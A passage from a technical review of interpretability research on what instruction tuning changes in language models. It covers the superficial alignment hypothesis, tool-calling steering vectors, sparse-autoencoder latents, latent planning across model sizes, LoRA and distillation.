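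The main objection to the claim about capabilities is that tuning improves reasoning. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) defines superficial knowledge as what a base model can do when only its final output layer is trained. Training that layer alone was not enough for good performance on reasoning tasks such as GSM8K. Other critics, including Lambert, point out that performance on many tasks keeps improving well beyond the first few examples.

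Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, reply that the disagreement comes from undefined terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". They propose to measure how much information someone must add to a model to reach a given score. If $\theta$ is the model and $\delta$ is the target score on task $T$, the *task complexity* is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target with the model's help:

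$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \left\{ \text{len}(P) : \text{score}(P_\theta) \ge \delta \right\}$$

The program can contain a prompt, training examples or added weights. The researchers use the model itself to compress any text in the program, so a token with a probability of 1/4 takes about two bits and a less predictable token takes more. Under this definition, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that a pre-trained model needs only short programs to do well on many tasks that would otherwise need very long ones.

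Vergara-Browne and colleagues found a program of only 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, that raised the base version of Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on GSM8K. None of the three base models they tested exceeded 30% without help. A program of similar length raised Olmo 3 7B's score for English-to-French translation from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of similarity to human translations. Programs that used the output-layer method did much worse than others of similar length, and the researchers see no reason why only changes to the output layer should count as superficial.

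The results for SmolLM3 3B, the only small model in the study, are less favourable to the original hypothesis. The best GSM8K score from the pre-trained model was 58.4%, and it needed a program of about 6 gigabytes, as large as the model's own weights. The best score from the post-trained model was 82.8%. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, the best scores were 49.6% from the pre-trained model and 70.5% from the post-trained one. Post-training had included training data for both tests, which may explain part of the gain. A better program for the pre-trained model might also exist, since the method can show that a score is reachable but can't rule out a higher one.

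The hypothesis therefore holds up only as a claim about how little a model needs to learn in tuning, which allows for changes beyond format. Pre-training supplies most of the facts and many of the abilities, and a small amount of added information makes them much easier to use. Tuning can also change when a model refuses and how much it relies on its context. With enough data, it may add reasoning ability that nobody has drawn out of the base model by simpler means.

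## Do model size and training method alter the result?

Model size and training method can both alter the result. Information follows a fairly similar general route through different small models, but how much tuning changes them varies widely, and small models lack some abilities altogether. The evidence on training method is more limited because most of it comes from arithmetic tasks or measurements of a model's output.

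### One procedure, different heads

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues followed circuits through the pre-training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used four simple tasks, including the "Mary and John" task and completing a year range. At each checkpoint, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

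Name mover heads appeared after about 2 to 8 billion tokens of training in models of very different sizes. Later in training, some heads lost their role and others took it over, but the circuit still carried out the same procedure. The procedure was also similar across model sizes, although larger models had larger circuits.

A low overlap between two lists of heads is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned a new procedure. Tigges and colleagues did not study fine-tuning, so it is unclear how often heads switch roles with each other during instruction tuning. Instruction tuning gives them less opportunity to switch because it is much shorter than pre-training and uses a lower learning rate, but it also trains the model on a different kind of text.

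The match between model families is less exact. In GPT-2 small, the negative name mover heads lower the score of the correct name, while heads of the same kind in Pythia lower the score of the wrong name, which helps the model answer correctly. Ablating these heads would therefore have opposite effects on the answer in the two families.

### Choosing a tool before and after tuning

Tool calling allows a more direct comparison of base and instruct models at several sizes. A model receives a list of tools, such as a weather service and a calculator, and has to write the name of the one that a request needs. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, recorded the activation just before the model writes the name. They averaged it over two example requests for each tool to get a *tool vector* $\bar h$. To switch a model from tool $a$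 to tool $b$, they added part of the difference between the two vectors to the last layer's activation $h$ on a new request:

$$h \leftarrow h + 0.7\,(\bar h_b - \bar h_a)$$

The table shows how often this made the model write the full name of the new tool, over all 210 ordered pairs of 15 tools. Only the first three models are small.

| Model | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 7% | 7% |
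| Gemma 3 1B | 7% | 31% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43% | 60% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 34% | 73% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62% | 78% |

A model that always named the same tool would score 7%. The practical maximum is about 79%, because four of the tool names begin with the same token and this method directly changes only the first token. The gap between the base and instruct versions grows from zero at 270 million parameters to 40 percentage points at 12 billion, then shrinks to 16 at 27 billion, partly because the largest instruct model has almost reached the maximum.

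The prompt format could also account for some of the gap, because the instruct models received their chat templates and the base models received a plain prompt.

In another test, Wu and colleagues replaced the last token's activation on a tool request with the one from a greeting. This changed the top token's score more in the instruct model than in the base model at every size, but the ratio of the two changes followed no trend with size. It was 4.0 at 270 million parameters, 12.3 at 1 billion, 3.2 at 4 billion and 5.1 at 12 billion. Most of these figures come from a single pair of requests, so they are rough.

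### What tuning changed near the output

Each token has an *output direction*, the direction in the last layer's activations that raises its logit. Wu and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the difference of two tool vectors and the difference of the output directions for the two tools' names. It was 0.07 in the base version of Gemma 3 4B and 0.12 in the instruct version. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.12 in the base version and 0.18 in the instruct version. Random directions gave about 0.013. Tuning made the alignment 1.5 to 1.9 times as strong, which suggests that it brought the model's choice of tool closer to the words that express it.

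Stronger alignment does not fully explain why instruct models are easier to steer. In a test on 30 pairs that checked only the first five characters of the name, steering worked on 97% of pairs in Gemma's instruct version and 50% in its base version. It worked on 77% in both versions of Llama, even though alignment was also stronger in Llama's instruct version.

Earlier layers changed less. Wu and colleagues took requests from a standard benchmark and identified the tool for each by finding the tool vector closest to the model's activation. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 4B, when they applied one version's vectors to the other version's activations, accuracy was 78% to 93% of that achieved with the other version's own vectors.

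At the last layer, the result depended on the direction of the transfer. The base model's vectors worked almost as well in the instruct model as the instruct model's own vectors did (52% accuracy compared with 55%). The instruct model's vectors did much worse in the base model, with 31% accuracy compared with 57% for the base model's own vectors. Guessing gives 20%. Du and colleagues found a similar asymmetry when they patched activations between base and tuned models.

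These accuracies do not prove that the base model has chosen a tool. A separate text encoder that received the request without the list of tools still identified the right tool 81% of the time, so the activation may mainly represent the topic of the request.

### Two models of the same size

Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B are about the same size, but tuning had much less to add in Qwen. The base version of Gemma named the right tool on 2% of tool-call requests, compared with 58% for the base version of Qwen. Supplying the opening of the expected format raised Qwen's accuracy to 80% but did not help Gemma, so an unfamiliar format does not fully explain Gemma's failures. Different pre-training data could explain the contrast. Results from Gemma alone could suggest that tuning creates the ability to call tools, even though Qwen had most of that ability before tuning.

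The instruct versions of Gemma and Qwen also differ in the relative effects of their attention heads and feed-forward layers. Wu and colleagues replaced each component's output with its output from a request for another tool. In Gemma, the strongest attention head had three times the effect of the strongest feed-forward layer. In Qwen, the two were nearly equal, and no single component had a large effect.

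Despite this, patching the attention output at the last token, about 70% of the way through the network, closed around 40% of the gap between the two tools' scores in both models. The choice reaches the last token at about the same relative depth in both models, but it is concentrated in a few heads in only one of them.

### Features without control

Feature counts are a poor guide to what a small model can do. Wu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to count the latents active for exactly one of the 15 tools.

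| Model | Depth in the network | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 67% | 49 | 9 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 83% | 77 | 16 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 65% | 19 | 125 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 50% | 49 | 50 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 65% | 73 | 36 |

The base version of the 270-million-parameter model has about five times as many tool-specific latents as the instruct version, yet neither can do the task, with each naming the right tool on one request in fifteen. Steering at more than four times the usual strength had no effect on the instruct version and only a small effect on the base version. The latents probably respond to the subject of a request, such as the weather, without influencing which tool name the model writes.

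Tuning also appears to remove tool-specific latents at 270 million parameters, add many at 1 billion, and either have little effect or remove them at 4 billion. Counts from different autoencoders are not directly comparable, so some of this variation may come from the autoencoders themselves. Still, a researcher who studied only the 1-billion-parameter model would have reported a large gain in tool-specific latents that the smaller and larger models do not show.

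### Abilities that appear only in larger models

Comparing a model before and after tuning can't show how tuning changes an ability if the model is too small to have it in either version. Planning, which Hanna and Ameisen (2026) study in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, is an example. They gave Qwen 3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which naturally continues with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model has to settle on "accountant" before writing the article. They count this as planning only if an internal representation of the later word causes the model both to write that word and to prepare a suitable context for it.

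The main experiments used tuned models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always chose "a" over "an". Accuracy on prompts where "an" was correct rose with size and exceeded 80% only in the 14-billion-parameter model. On a second task, choosing "is" or "are" before a number, models with at least 8 billion parameters were reliable, so the size at which planning appears depends on the task.

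The small models sometimes failed even when they had the information they needed. Given a sentence about one remaining dog, they could compute the number but did not use it to choose the verb, and wrote "there are 1 dog".

Hanna and Ameisen looked for a mechanism using *transcoders*, which are related to sparse autoencoders and approximate a feed-forward layer with interpretable latents. In the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, they found latents for the planned word, such as "accountant". When a model had wrongly assigned a higher probability to "a", multiplying the activity of these latents by five made "an" much more likely. Amplifying random latents did not have this effect. The effect was much weaker when the researchers held all other latents fixed, so the planned-word latents act mostly through intermediate steps, including latents that promote "a" or "an".

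The 4-billion-parameter model therefore has a weak version of a mechanism that works reliably in the largest one. When the mechanism fails, few of the relevant latents are active, and in the smaller models there are seldom any. This is a difference between model sizes, not an effect of tuning, but it resembles reweighting. It also shows why a circuit's absence from a 1-billion-parameter model is little evidence of what tuning does to the same circuit in a larger one.

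### Training a few weights or all of them

Many people who tune small models use LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. The weights it adds to each original matrix $W$ form two thin matrices, and their product is the correction:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 2,048 rows and columns, it contains about 4.2 million weights. With a rank of 8, $B$ has 2,048 rows and 8 columns, and $A$ has 8 rows and 2,048 columns. Together they have 32,768 weights, or 0.8% as many as $W$.

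The small number of weights limits the form of the change. For an input $x$, the correction adds $B(Ax)$ to the output. The matrix $A$ reduces $x$ to eight numbers, and $B$ uses them to combine eight fixed directions. However long training lasts, the correction can change this matrix's output only along those eight directions. Full fine-tuning has no such limit, so two models trained by the different methods could behave alike even though their weights changed in quite different ways.

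LoRA and full fine-tuning have had similar effects on circuits so far. LLaMA-7B's original heads did almost equally well on the box task whether the arithmetic training used LoRA or updated all the weights, and Wang, Hu and colleagues saw the same general pattern of changing edges with both methods.

Neither experiment used broad instruction data. A low-rank correction might be enough to strengthen one skill but too restrictive for a mixture of tasks, so the similarity may not hold for instruction tuning.

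### Distillation on Dolly

In distillation, a small student model imitates a larger teacher. Plain fine-tuning rewards the student only for the token that appears in the written answer. In the standard form of distillation, the student matches the teacher's probability $p_T$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_v p_T(v) \log \frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)}$$

If the teacher gives "Paris" a probability of 0.70 and "The" 0.25 as the first word of an answer, the student learns to give both words substantial probability.

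*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* compares plain fine-tuning with six forms of distillation, all on the Dolly dataset. The small student models were GPT-2 with 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 billion parameters and OPT with 1.3 and 2.7 billion. The researchers masked words in the instruction and measured how the probability of the reference answer changed, but did not examine activations.

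Let $v(S)$ be the model's score for the answer when only the words in the set $S$ are visible. The *interaction* of those words is the part of the score that appears only when all of them are present:

$$I_S = \sum_{S' \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|S'|}\, v(S')$$

The phrase "green hand" can mean a beginner, but neither word means that alone. Suppose the score for "beginner" is −3.0 with both words masked, −2.8 with only "green" visible, −2.5 with only "hand" visible, and −0.5 with both visible. The interaction is −0.5 + 2.8 + 2.5 − 3.0, or 1.8. The study used 13 words per instruction, which gives 8,191 interactions.

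After distillation, most interactions were close to zero and a few accounted for most of the effect. In base models the effect was spread much more evenly, and plain fine-tuning did not concentrate it as much as distillation did. The change was greatest for interactions among many words.

The researchers conclude that distillation makes a student model keep its teacher's important interactions and discard the rest. To test this, they took the strongest 10% of interactions in each model and measured what percentage the student shared with its teacher, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

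| Student | Before training | After distillation, range over six methods |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 0.1B | 19.8% | 23.1–27.0% |
| GPT-2 0.3B | 23.0% | 25.7–31.6% |
| GPT-2 0.7B | 24.7% | 26.3–33.0% |
| OPT 1.3B | 22.0% | 21.5–26.5% |
| OPT 2.7B | 23.1% | 26.2–31.4% |

The overlap between the student's strongest interactions and the teacher's usually rises, but about 70% or more of the student's still differ. The comparison also leaves out the students trained with plain fine-tuning, so training on Dolly in any form might produce part of the increase.

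One of the six methods simply fine-tunes the student on answers that the teacher wrote, just as Alpaca was fine-tuned on an OpenAI model's answers. In the smallest GPT-2 student, this method concentrated the many-word interactions more than the other five did. The source of the answers could therefore matter more than whether the loss function makes the student match the teacher's probabilities.

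These results concern which combinations of words affect the answer, but two models could respond to the same combinations through different circuits. The results are still a reason for caution about released instruct models that learned partly from a larger model, such as Llama 3.2 1B and SmolLM2. If such a model differs from one tuned on human answers, the difference might come from the larger model rather than from instruction tuning in general.

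### Separating the training stages

Wu and colleagues compared base models with the final releases, so their results don't show which training stage builds the mechanism for choosing tools. Checkpoints saved between the stages can answer this kind of question. Bigoulaeva and colleagues' measurements suggest that, in the middle layers of OLMo 2 1B, instruction tuning produced nearly all of the separation between the heads for antonyms and those for comparatives, and that preference tuning added little.

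At 7 to 8 billion parameters, the later training stages contributed more to some changes, such as the task vectors in OLMo 2 and the interaction between early and late layers in Tülu 3. But Tülu 3's tendency to follow a user's hint was already strong after instruction tuning. Instruction tuning's share of the difference between a base model and its instruct version therefore depends on the behaviour, and the share found in larger models may not hold for small ones.
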